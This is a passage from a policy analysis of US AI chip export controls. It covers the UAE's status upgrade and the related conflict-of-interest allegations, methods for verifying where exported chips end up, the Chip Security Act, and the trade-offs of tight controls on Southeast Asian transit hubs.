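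The July rule drew more specific objections. Politico's *Staff warned of major security risks from giving UAE new tech access* reported that the administration had ignored warnings from career staff at the Commerce Department. It cited three former officials with knowledge of the warnings and two other people. In an August letter released by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Warren wrote that the staff had warned of diversion to China, and asked for any analysis the department had done before acting.

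Warren also objected that the UAE belongs to none of the four international groups that coordinate export controls, which cover nuclear, missile, chemical and biological, and conventional military technology. She wrote that every other country in A:5 belongs to at least one. BIS marked the UAE under A:5 in the rule's table but not under any of the four columns for those groups, which confirms her first point. Membership would have committed the UAE to common standards on the military goods that STA now lets its government buy, but it would not have addressed the main concern about chips, because none of the four groups exists to police rented computing power.

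In a letter, two House Democrats, Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks, asked what Emirati conduct had changed to justify the upgrade and requested the text of any agreement with the UAE on diversion (Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove, 2026). The letter links the UAE's old status to American arms embargoes, but those belong to D:5, and the UAE was in D:3 and D:4.

BIS's reasons for the upgrade were mostly about the alliance. It cited the UAE's status as a major defense partner, its investments in the United States, and its support for "Operation Epic Fury", the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026. Wartime support may deserve a reward, but it is not evidence about who uses the computers in Abu Dhabi. BIS also praised the UAE's commitment to preventing diversion. According to TNW, Sheikh Tahnoon approached the White House directly after the war began.

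The Jerusalem Post reports that supporters argued shutting the UAE out would push it toward Beijing. Other critics worried more about the war than about China. Just Security cites Iranian missile strikes on Amazon data centers in Bahrain as a reason not to put important AI infrastructure in the Gulf, whatever its owners do to prevent diversion.

### The Trump family's Emirati investors

The most serious charge against the administration is that Emirati money influenced its decisions. In January 2025, days before President Trump's inauguration, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that Trump's sons helped found. The Wall Street Journal made the stake public a year later. By then the administration had agreed to the May 2025 framework and approved chips for G42, whose chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon.

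Warren puts the Emirati investment at about half a billion dollars. Kamlager-Dove and Meeks cite reports that the Trump family received about $187 million from the deal. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026), Warren puts the amount for the president himself at $263 million. These amounts come from different reports and should not be added together.

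MGX has a separate connection to World Liberty Financial. It used the company's stablecoin, USD1, to pay for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX*. A stablecoin is a digital token meant to keep the value of a dollar. The issuer usually holds dollars or government bonds against the tokens and keeps the interest, so a $2 billion purchase can earn it a lot of interest. The July rule then included a sentence promising MGX favorable review.

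The administration's defenders deny any connection. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes one reply, that the president's assets "are in a trust managed by his children" and that he has no conflicts of interest. Such a trust can keep him from managing the assets, but it does not by itself prevent him or his family from profiting. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified in July 2026 that he had not discussed export restrictions on the UAE with World Liberty Financial or the president's family. According to Kamlager-Dove, he did not answer when asked whether Lutnick had.

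According to TNW, Helberg denied at the February hearing that the UAE had received anything it would not have got anyway, saying that selling AI chips abroad is American policy. G42 similarly credits its July approval to "years of constructive engagement across multiple U.S. administrations".

Some evidence supports this view. The Biden administration licensed chips for Microsoft's Emirati sites before anyone bought into World Liberty Financial, and Saudi Arabia's Humain got the same number of chips as G42 on the same day. The July rule is harder to explain as general policy, since it gave the UAE a special status and singled out MGX by name. The war could also explain the country's upgrade, but it doesn't obviously explain the sentence about MGX.

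TNW notes that no investigation has found improper conduct. The order of events is consistent with someone having bought influence, but also with the administration having wanted to sell chips anyway. The lawmakers have requested records of how BIS reached the decision, and those would be much better evidence than the dates.

### After the November 2026 rule

The license requirement that BIS restored in November 2026 exempted countries in A:5. Unless BIS also named the UAE in that requirement, an unlisted Emirati company could argue that it no longer needs a license for the strongest chips. It would still need one for the weaker chips covered by 3A090.b, because the July rule names the UAE in that provision. BIS probably did not intend this odd result, and an exporter would be unwise to rely on it without asking the agency.

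The new limit on Chinese customers applies to approved recipients, because listing in Supplement No. 8 does not override the end-use and end-user controls in part 744. The 12 million TPP threshold equals only about 1 percent of the GB300s that BIS approved for G42 in 2025.

As of early December 2026, neither BIS nor G42 appears to have announced an extension of the April deadline or a sale of the company. G42 has four months left to become an American company or persuade BIS to renew its approval. Otherwise, it will have to go back to applying for licenses.

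## How chips can be checked after sale

G42 has promised to keep its American chips under control in the UAE, and buyers elsewhere who need a license must also name a destination. To check later whether the chips are still there, someone has to visit the site, examine records or get a signal from the chips themselves.

### What BIS can do itself

BIS uses two kinds of end-use check. In a pre-license check, officials look into a buyer before they decide on an application. In a post-shipment verification, an export control officer checks after delivery that the goods are where they should be, so only this second check can reveal that a server has gone missing.

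Officers verify less than 1 percent of the items exported to China and Hong Kong each year, according to the Commerce Department's inspector general (Commerce OIG 2026). That figure covers all goods, so the rate for AI chips may differ, and it doesn't cover checks in Malaysia or the UAE. The BIS officer in the UAE cannot visit every trader there. American officers abroad also depend on the host government, as when Singaporean officers joined their inspection of Megaspeed.

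BIS has grown, but mostly for work other than monitoring chips. Congress's audit agency, GAO, found that BIS's funding roughly doubled between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, and its funded positions rose from 403 to 585. BIS spent much of the recent increase on controls against Russia and on a new office for protecting American communications technology. GAO also found that BIS had no long-term plan for how many people it needs.

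The budget requests since then are much larger. For fiscal year 2026, BIS (2025) put its defense-related spending at $239 million, about twice the 2024 level, partly to pay for more enforcement abroad. For 2027, the administration requested $450 million for the whole agency. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even this would close the gap, citing outdated technology as well as a lack of money.

### What Malaysia adds

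A hub's own government can search a warehouse or stop a truck without asking anyone's permission. Malaysia's July 2025 export permit rule gives its customs officers a reason to do so, as in the October 2026 airport seizure.

The rule still relies on somebody noticing the chips, since a smuggler who describes servers as electric components won't apply for a permit. It also covers only chips leaving the country, so customs has no import licenses to compare with the permits.

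The rule also does not help with remote access. Teoh reports that Malaysian data centers do not have to disclose their end users, but people in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. Some of that capacity is probably used for ordinary computing rather than AI. Malaysian officials visit data centers, including sites where Megaspeed's subsidiary rents space, but the trade ministry has said a visit does not clear a company.

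Nvidia itself requires the cloud companies it works with to give it some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49 percent of their services. This limit is looser than the November 2026 control, except at small sites. An operator with 2,000 H100s could rent 980 of them to Chinese customers under Nvidia's limit, but needs a BIS license to rent them more than 757.

### Ten methods and who would use them

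Avellar and Grunewald assessed ten ways of checking chips and customers that could be working within about a year. BIS could carry out some itself, exporters could carry out others, and independent auditors could do much of the rest. BIS would need to accredit the auditors, but it has no system for doing so.

| Method | Who does it | Rated effectiveness | In use for export controls or similar checks? |
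|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | BIS, exporter or auditor | Low | In similar form |
| On-site inspection | BIS or auditor | High | Yes |
| Fixed video cameras | BIS or auditor | Medium | In similar form |
| Video walkthrough | BIS or auditor | Medium | In similar form |
| Random return requests | BIS, with help from auditors | High | No |
| Delay-based location | Chip maker, at BIS's request | High | No |
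| Enhanced customer checks | Exporter or auditor | Medium | Yes |
| Audits of customer checks | Auditor and BIS | Medium | In similar form |
| Comparing declared use with line of business | Auditor | Low | In similar form |
| Cloud audits | Cloud provider, reporting to BIS or an auditor | Medium | No |

The ratings are Avellar and Grunewald's judgments, not test results. A "high" rating means even a well-funded, state-linked buyer would find the method hard to evade.

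### Documents and site visits

An auditor can trace documents by picking chips at random and following each one through contracts, invoices, shipping records and warehouse logs to the building where it ended up. This can expose a careless fraud, for example if a seller invoiced 60 servers and the customer's warehouse logged only 40. It fails if the documents are false but consistent. Foreign resellers also have little reason to share their records, so Avellar and Grunewald would use the method mainly to check American companies' direct sales.

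An on-site inspector compares the serial numbers in the racks with a list of what should be there. BIS often has no such list, because its export records don't track what each building holds and its general record-keeping rules don't require inventories. BIS has required data centers with its "validated end user" status to keep inventory logs and report twice a year, and it could require the same of other buyers.

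A list and a site visit may still not be enough to detect diversion, because an inspector who only counts boxes and reads stickers will pass replicas. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the conspirators set up non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

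Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the identity of everyone who guides the inspectors, looking for signs of tampering with labels, and testing whether the equipment works. The best test is to switch on a server and verify its chips' identities. Each advanced AI chip contains a unique cryptographic key that it can use to sign a random message from the inspector. A replica has no key, so it can't produce the signature. Without that test, on-site inspections seem to deserve a lower rating than "high".

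Inspections also tend to check only what a buyer has declared. In the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) focused on known facilities in Iraq and missed a secret nuclear weapons program. Similarly, chip inspectors could find nothing wrong at a data center while diverted servers sat in an undeclared warehouse.

### How many serial numbers to check

Inspectors do not need to check every chip. If a share *p* of the chips is missing and an inspector checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one gap is

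1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With 2 percent missing and 150 serial numbers checked, that is

1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95,

or about 95 percent. The size of the data center hardly matters. The same 150 checks work about equally well whether 200 chips are missing out of 10,000 or 700 out of 35,000.

The fewer chips are missing, the more checks it takes to discover that any are. If 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips had really been missing, as Nvidia's audit first suggested, a random sample of seven would probably have revealed it. If only 0.1 percent are missing, 150 checks have about a 14 percent chance of finding a gap, and reaching 95 percent takes about 3,000 checks.

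The formula assumes that the inspector picks individual chips from the whole inventory. Checking all eight chips in each of 19 servers, 152 chips in total, would be quicker. But smugglers usually move whole servers, so this amounts to only 19 independent checks, and the chance of finding a gap falls to 32 percent.

A gap in the count does not prove diversion, because operators also replace faulty chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing center, which replaced about 0.45 percent of them each year because of hardware faults. At that rate, an operator with 35,000 chips would replace nearly 160 a year. An honest operator should have repair records for these chips, and an inspector should ask to see those records.

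### Cameras and random returns

Inspectors can use video to check a data center without traveling to it. Fixed cameras can run continuously, as the IAEA's do with nuclear material, or an employee can carry a camera through the data center while a remote auditor directs them. Both methods can show whether racks are where the operator says they are.

The main danger is that an operator could replace the live feed with video that AI generates in real time. To make this harder, the auditor can ask the employee, without warning, to hold up a code or open a particular rack. Fixed cameras can carry a cryptographic certificate that identifies the device, and each can be placed in view of another, which would record anyone tampering with it. These measures don't detect a good physical replica, which looks as convincing on video as in person, so the auditor would again need a signature from the chip.

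BIS could also run a random return program. It would pick serial numbers at random from a central register and give each owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff would check the chips and send them back. BIS could lend replacements from a reserve to keep the owner's servers running.

Avellar and Grunewald believe the short deadline helps confirm that a chip was already in the country, but this holds only if the owner can't bring it back in time. A flight from southern China to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours, so a smuggler with a good courier might return one chip in time. Requiring a known shipping company such as DHL makes this harder. Returning 150 chips at once, after pulling them from servers that a Chinese customer is using, would be very difficult.

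The program's cost is a more serious problem. A sample of 150 chips is worth roughly $4 million to $6 million, and embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognize a chip marked with another chip's serial number. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk countries such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. BIS would first have to create the register.

### Measuring distance by delay

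A chip that is switched on and connected to a network can help show where it is. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a random message. The chip signs the message with its secret key and replies at once, and the server measures the round-trip time. No signal can travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves the chip is near the server.

Light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond. Suppose a landmark server in Abu Dhabi gets a reply after 10 milliseconds. The signal spent at most 5 milliseconds traveling each way, so the chip is no more than

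5 × 200 = 1,000 km

away. China is about 2,400 kilometers from Abu Dhabi at its nearest point, and a reply from there would take at least 24 milliseconds. The chip is therefore outside China. Even a radio link at the full speed of light, 300 kilometers per millisecond, would extend the limit only to 1,500 kilometers.

The same reply does not show that the chip is in the UAE, because southern Iran is also within 1,000 kilometers, and Iran is under an American embargo too. Other hubs need stricter time limits. The Chinese border is only a little over 800 kilometers from Bangkok, so a landmark server there would need a reply within about 8 milliseconds to rule out China.

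An owner can slow the signal by routing it along a detour, but that only makes the chip look farther away than it is. Avellar and Grunewald also warn that high-speed private fiber can make a chip appear to be somewhere else. This works against a system that estimates locations from typical internet delays, but not against a limit based on the speed of light. To get around that limit, a smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key and put it in a device near the landmark, or take control of the landmark server.

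An easier way to evade the check is to leave it unanswered. A chip can't respond if it is in a crate or in a data center that blocks the messages. The method can therefore clear chips that respond, but somebody still has to investigate those that don't. This requires a register of where each chip should be and a rule that a chip's owner must explain a missing response.

Cost is not a serious obstacle. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million for the chip's internal software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of landmark servers. The top of that yearly range is about the value of the 30 servers seized in Kuala Lumpur.

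### Nvidia's software and a proposal for 5G

Developers have built a basic version of the delay check for the H100. Nvidia has confirmed that it is working on a version that uses delays to its own servers, and the feature will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips.

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centers. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country the chips are in but would not elaborate on whether the technology could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

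Operators choose whether to install Fleet Intelligence and, as Rajaraman and colleagues point out, can disable or remove it. An honest operator could use it to reassure BIS or find a stolen server, but a smuggler would leave it off.

Rajaraman and colleagues, engineers at Texas A&M University, propose a location check outside the operator's control. They would build a 5G radio into the same package as the chip, along with a circuit that can stop the chip from computing. A licensed phone company would run a small private 5G network at each approved data center. The system would repeatedly check that the chip was there, and each successful check would allow the chip to run for a limited time.

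A smuggler could try to move the chip and relay its radio messages over fiber to the approved site. The relay adds delay, but honest replies vary in speed too, and the checker has to accept nearly all of them. Any gap between the fastest and slowest acceptable reply gives the smuggler room to hide:

hidden distance ≈ 200 km per ms × gap ÷ 2.

In the researchers' simulations of ordinary 5G, the gap was 39.28 milliseconds, enough to hide a relay of about 3,900 kilometers in the best case for the smuggler. With a low-latency 5G service designed for uses such as remote surgery, the gap fell to 2.60 milliseconds, or 260 kilometers, and the system rejected every reply from a relay of 300 kilometers or more. With ordinary 5G, the system rejected less than half a percent of replies at 1,000 kilometers, so ordinary 5G would be useless for this check in Bangkok.

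The researchers also simulated a stricter rule that permanently locks a chip after one late reply. It disabled 11 of 20 honest chips within 1,000 checks, because even honest chips occasionally reply late. Temporary permission avoids permanent lockouts, since an honest chip stops working only until its next successful check.

All of these results come from simulations with one chip and no other traffic. A real site would have hundreds or thousands of chips sharing the network, and nobody has measured how the delays would change. The design also requires a new chip package, so it can't help with the millions of chips already sold.

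### Checking customers and cloud use

The methods described so far locate hardware. To find out who is behind a buyer, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that exporters check high-risk buyers more thoroughly. The exporter would collect the names of owners, directors and major shareholders, the address of the data center and the intended use, then compare them with the Entity List and sanctions lists. Commercial software can search company records for hidden links to China.

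These searches depend on the quality of the records, so they can miss a local nominee, and they provide information about the buyer only as of the day of the sale.

An auditor can check that the exporter did this work and did not avoid awkward answers. The weakness is that exporters themselves would report which customers are large enough to require an audit. BIS could compare those reports with its own shipment records to find missing customers. A simpler check is to compare a customer's declared use with its known business. A small biology laboratory that orders thousands of chips should raise questions, but a smuggler can get around this check by setting up a company whose stated business is cloud computing.

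Cloud audits became more important with the November 2026 rule on Chinese customers. Avellar and Grunewald, who were writing before that rule, would have cloud providers calculate each customer's total use from billing and allocation records:

operations = peak speed × utilization × seconds × number of chips.

For example, take a customer that rents 750 H100s for 90 days and uses them at 40 percent of their peak speed. At 16 bits, that peak is about 989 trillion operations per second, so the total is

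989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7,776,000 × 750 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

The November rule limits computing power rather than total work, so an auditor checking compliance would need the allocation records for the busiest moment.

Providers already keep these records for billing. Ansari rates their use for monitoring as currently feasible but notes that each provider sees only its own customers, so a customer that splits its rentals among providers would look small to all of them. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share information about suspicious customers, as banks do to detect fraud.

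Auditors may also want to know what the chips are doing. Ansari cites software that recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. To apply the November rule, which exempts recommender systems but not language models, the software would also have to distinguish between training one and training the other.

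### The Chip Security Act

Most of these checks are still voluntary. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill, would require some form of location check on exported AI chips. The original text (Office of Rep. Huizenga, *Chip Security Act*, 2025) would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a revised version in March 2026.

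Representative Bill Huizenga then offered it as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, gave the department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on AI data-center chips sent abroad. The term covers more than signals from the chip. It includes:

- periodic inspections or inventories at the buyer's site
- regular statements from an American company, or another one that the department trusts, that it can account for all its chips
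- location checks using a landmark server

The department could use different methods for different regions and companies. For example, it could rely on an American cloud company's statements in one place and require location signals from a local reseller's customers in another. It could also record where each exported chip is and who uses it, which would give inspectors a list they now lack.

The department would not have to require a kill switch, any location check that needs a hardware change, or a feature that stops chips from working outside an approved area. The 5G proposal includes both a new chip package and a way to halt the chip, so it goes well beyond what the amendment would require.

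Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticizes the word "periodic" because a company that knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them. The Super Micro allegations lend some support to this criticism, although the word doesn't prevent the department from ordering surprise visits. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also objects to the deadlines because stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after the Act passes, and AI chips can be obsolete by then.

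The reporting requirement also became weaker. The March version required a rule making companies tell BIS when a check fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be. Under Huizenga's June amendment, the rule "may include" that duty. Most smuggled chips will not respond to checks, so the checks are little use against smuggling unless companies have to report failures.

On December 3, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to attach the Act and two other chip bills to the defense bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defense bill on December 8. On December 9, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that the Act was in the House's final version and that Congress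 was on track to pass it within days. The Act was not yet law then, and negotiators may have changed details of the June text.

### Objections to tracking chips

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking, though they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about his account, Newsroom America reports.

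Foster has an interest in the bill, but the working H100 prototype and Nvidia's own project support his position. The industry can still fairly call the system untested at worldwide scale and against users who try to cheat it. Its claim that verification is infeasible is harder to defend when site inspections and company statements also count as verification.

A more serious objection is that new security features in AI chips could give attackers a way in. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises this concern and compares the Act to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s. Clipper had a built-in way for the authorities to read users' messages, and in 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a major flaw in it.

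The comparison is only partly right, because Clipper gave the authorities access to what people said, whereas a location check needs only a signed reply to a random message. But any software that accepts outside messages can contain mistakes, and one here could affect a very large number of expensive chips at once. Huizenga's amendment states that the department need not require anything that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity, which protects against a bad design if officials recognize it as one.

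In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, the Heritage Foundation responds to privacy concerns by arguing that a delay check can confirm a chip's location without sending any other data. The signal does not contain anything about the customer's models or users, but the record of locations and end users that the department could keep raises more concern because it would show who owns how much computing power and where. Companies and foreign governments may consider that information sensitive, and a foreign intelligence service would probably want it.

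Buyers in places like Abu Dhabi or Kuala Lumpur may also worry that Washington will later turn a location check into a remote off switch. The June amendment does not require such a switch, but Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. It would require licenses to operate advanced chips, and a system would verify the license before a chip could connect. Buyers who expect such a law might look for a supplier outside the United States.

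Huizenga's amendment allowed the Commerce Department to waive the requirements only if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and if the department's other powers had not dealt with competition from untracked foreign chips. A drop in sales alone would not justify a waiver.

Supporters argue that checks could help American companies sell more chips. The Foundation for American Innovation, in *The Chip Security Act*, reasons that the United States can export more freely if it knows that chips stay with their intended buyers. Under the June text, the department would have to recommend where it could relax export controls for chips with security mechanisms. A buyer in Malaysia might well accept a location check in exchange for a quick license. But the bill would not guarantee the quick license, because the department would only have to make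 recommendations.

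## The arguments over tight controls on transit states

Checks on chips after sale are still mostly voluntary, so Washington relies mainly on licenses to prevent diversion through other countries. Supporters of tight licensing think the security gain is worth the lost trade. Opponents think it pushes buyers toward Chinese suppliers and punishes honest companies for what smugglers do. The restrictions of November 2026 have so far provided only a few weeks of evidence on the costs.

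### How much the leaked chips matter

The main argument for tight controls is that smuggled chips provide much of China's computing power, about a third by Epoch AI's median estimate. That share may understate their value, because Chinese developers have no good substitute for a smuggled B200 when training models. Leading developers such as DeepSeek still train their models largely on Nvidia chips and use more Chinese chips to run the finished models, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

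The best reply is that better software can make up for weaker chips. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) examines Hunyuan-Large, a model that the Chinese company Tencent released in November 2024. Tencent trained it on H20s, which Nvidia could still sell to China at the time. Tencent saved computing power by activating only part of the model at a time and using 16-bit numbers for much of the work. It also split the model across many chips so that no single chip had to hold all of it. The paper concludes that controls based on hardware thresholds are unreliable.

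Their case is good evidence that the 2024 thresholds were too loose. It is weaker evidence that chips don't matter, because Tencent still needed Nvidia's hardware and American developers can use the same techniques on more and better chips.

Tighter controls on transit hubs would stop only some of the smuggling. If they had stopped half of Epoch's 660,000 H100-equivalents, China's total at the end of 2025 would have been

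330,000 ÷ 1,860,000 ≈ 18 percent

lower. That would have been a real loss for Chinese developers, but it would still have left them with about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The Bloomberg report describes the smuggled quantities as "modest", which is hard to square with Epoch's estimate, but it gives no number.

### Which mistakes can be undone

One argument for refusing doubtful applications is that BIS can correct a mistaken refusal by approving the next application, but it can't recover a server that has been diverted to Shenzhen. The House committee chairmen who wanted an intelligence assessment before any sensitive technology went to G42 reasoned along similar lines.

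However, a leaked chip loses much of its importance within a few years. Huawei plans to release new AI chips in 2027 and 2028, each with twice the computing power of the one before. By 2028, a chip that matched Huawei's best in 2026 would be only a quarter as fast as its newest. This only partly reduces the harm from a leak, because a developer can train several models in two years.

Refusing an export license can also have lasting effects. A data center operator that buys Huawei's chips because it couldn't get Nvidia's will write its software for them and may keep buying them for years. Officials therefore have to weigh the risk of diversion against the risk of losing buyers to Huawei, and both are hard to reverse.

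The argument is weaker for rented chips, because the operator can cut off the customer. But once a Chinese company has trained and downloaded a model, that model is as hard to get back as a smuggled server.

### Whether hubs act without pressure

BIS's threat to penalize countries that "tolerate evasion" makes sense if transit hubs police themselves only under pressure. The UAE published its export control law about seven months after an American threat in 2007. Malaysia's export permit rule of July 2025 followed allegations of chip smuggling, Teoh reports. Malaysia's response to events in November 2026 fits the same pattern:

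- On November 10, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said Megaspeed's local subsidiary was not under investigation.
- On November 16, the United States announced its new rule.
- By November 19, Malaysia was investigating the subsidiary, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).
- The same day, a deputy minister said the government would review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports (Alhadjri and Zain (2026), in *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*).
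- After the United States put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, the trade ministry had data centers told not to host, lease space to or serve any of the seven (Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*).

News coverage of Megaspeed throughout this period added to the pressure from the American rule. Singapore is a partial exception, because its police and customs began investigating several companies in February 2025, 21 months before the rule.

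Pressure alone doesn't give a government the information it needs. Malaysia has asked Washington for a list of importers, which would let it track shipments in a public registry, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). But Malaysia could also collect the names itself by requiring import licenses.

### Large clusters in the Gulf

Some objections to exporting chips are unrelated to smuggling. In 2025, Senate Democrats argued that the Gulf deals would deprive American developers of chips they needed at home. CEPA added that the United States was struggling to supply enough electricity for its own data centers. It warned that the Saudis and Emiratis would gain "immense long-term leverage" if American cloud companies came to depend on Gulf energy to train their models.

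David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied that American operators would run most of the computing power and that the UAE would make matching investments in the United States. Those investments help with the shortage of data centers but not with a shortage of chips, since the data centers they fund need chips too.

Having American companies operate a data center also doesn't give the United States full control of it. Chavez explains that at Stargate UAE, the campus G42 is building, companies such as OpenAI and Oracle are expected to run the AI systems, while the UAE controls the buildings through G42. In a dispute, the UAE could cut the power immediately. The United States could stop selling new chips, but the chips already there would remain useful for years.

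The Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centers in Bahrain showed that the physical risk is real too. Such an attack can destroy American computing power without giving any to China. Export licenses could limit how many chips are exposed to attack, but the July 2026 rule, which BIS issued after the war began, set no such limit for approved recipients. The argument from physical risk also has little bearing on Malaysia or Brazil.

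### Whether Huawei can replace Nvidia

The main competitive argument against tight controls is that a buyer that can't get Nvidia's chips will buy Huawei's. The buyer's engineers will learn Huawei's software, its next order will probably go to Huawei too, and the revenue will help Huawei design better chips. The United States would lose the customer and the power to set conditions on how that customer uses its chips. Sacks defended the Gulf deals on similar grounds, saying they would "cement American technology as the global standard" before competitors caught up.

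The most prominent example is Malaysia. In September 2026, it was leaning toward Huawei for a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) project to give it more control over national data, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026). Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project* reports that choosing Huawei would make Malaysia the first foreign government known to pick Chinese AI chips over American ones. Malaysia was considering the Ascend 910C but had not announced a decision (Wang, 2026, *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*).

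Huawei is also competing to build an AI data center for Egypt's government, which led the Trump administration to work on a rival offer, according to the Ukrainian version of the Bloomberg story (Сизов, 2026, *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США*). In June, Huawei's regional cloud chief said in Rio de Janeiro that the company was considering using its Ascend chips in Latin America (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*).

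The timing of the Malaysian plan weakens it as evidence. In September, Malaysian buyers could still get Nvidia chips without a destination license, so the November rule can't have pushed them to Huawei. The government wanted control over its data and may also have feared future American restrictions. A country with these concerns might choose Huawei for some projects even if American rules were loose.

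Huawei also has few chips to spare. The Straits Times reports that the company can't make enough to meet demand in China and recently raised the price of one model, the Ascend 950DT, by 60 percent. Export controls have cut Huawei off from the newest AI memory made by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. It now designs its own memory but has published few details about production.

DeepSeek alone plans to use at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at one data center in Inner Mongolia. If Malaysia spent its entire $494 million on servers, it would get about 13,000 to 20,000 chips at $25,000 to $37,500 each, the price range that Epoch AI's case figures imply for Nvidia hardware. Huawei's prices may differ, but Malaysia's project is clearly much smaller than DeepSeek's. In 2026, Huawei can probably supply a few prestigious government projects abroad, but not replace Nvidia across Southeast Asia.

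While supplies are this short, every chip Huawei exports leaves one fewer for Chinese developers. If Huawei sold chips to Malaysia, the United States would lose some influence there, but the sale would slightly reduce China's computing power in the short run.

Huawei's chips would also be a poor substitute for Nvidia's in many of the affected data centers. Those that train models for Chinese customers attract that business by offering Nvidia chips, and the customers can already use Huawei's at home. The substitution argument is stronger for data centers that run finished models, because Huawei's chips run models better than they train them.

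This argument will also become stronger if Huawei can increase production. The company says it will soon be able to link as many as 100,000 chips in one cluster, which could partly make up for slower individual chips. A Morgan Stanley analyst quoted in the article thinks the effective gap with Nvidia is narrowing. The risk of substitution is low in 2026 but could therefore be higher by 2028.

### What American companies stand to lose

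The controls are likely to be much less costly than Nvidia's Singapore revenue makes them look. Nvidia booked $104 billion in revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, up 72 percent in a year, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026). Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales but used only 1 percent of the chips, according to Tham's *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use, won’t allow circumvention* (2026). Most of the other chips billed there never entered the country. The license depends on where the chips end up, so the new requirement for Singapore should not affect a server billed there and delivered to Texas.

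(The gap between 22 percent and 1 percent isn't a measure of smuggling either. Companies often route invoices through a regional office.)

The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) points out that the license exemption could give American cloud companies an advantage in Thailand. A Thai operator that waits for a license while an American competitor installs the same servers will reasonably suspect protectionism, even though the exemption has a security purpose.

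Nvidia's own loss depends on whether it can sell the chips elsewhere. If the Senate Democrats were right that American developers were short of chips, Nvidia could sell many of the chips to those developers instead, at least while the shortage lasted.

The loss of influence is harder to measure. CEPA describes the Biden administration's controls as a system that often "hurts friends as much as adversaries", and notes the AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted sales to allies such as Poland and Estonia. Chavez argues that Gulf partnerships can bring American security practices into foreign data centers, but warns that without good oversight they could be "technically American, but strategically unaligned". Selling chips abroad brings little influence unless the seller also gets a say in how buyers use them.

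### Nvidia's shipment halt

On November 26, 2026, a week after the new rule took effect, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told manufacturers to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Super Micro told buyers there that Nvidia would not let their orders ship, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). It was unclear whether the halt was temporary. Brazil, which the new license requirement also covers, was not named.

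The halt went further than the rule, which requires licenses but doesn't ban shipments. Nvidia and its partners were still working out how to comply. Cloud providers with Chinese customers also faced the 90-day deadline for their own licenses. One executive told the Financial Times that nobody knew how to apply and called the result "sheer chaos in the region".

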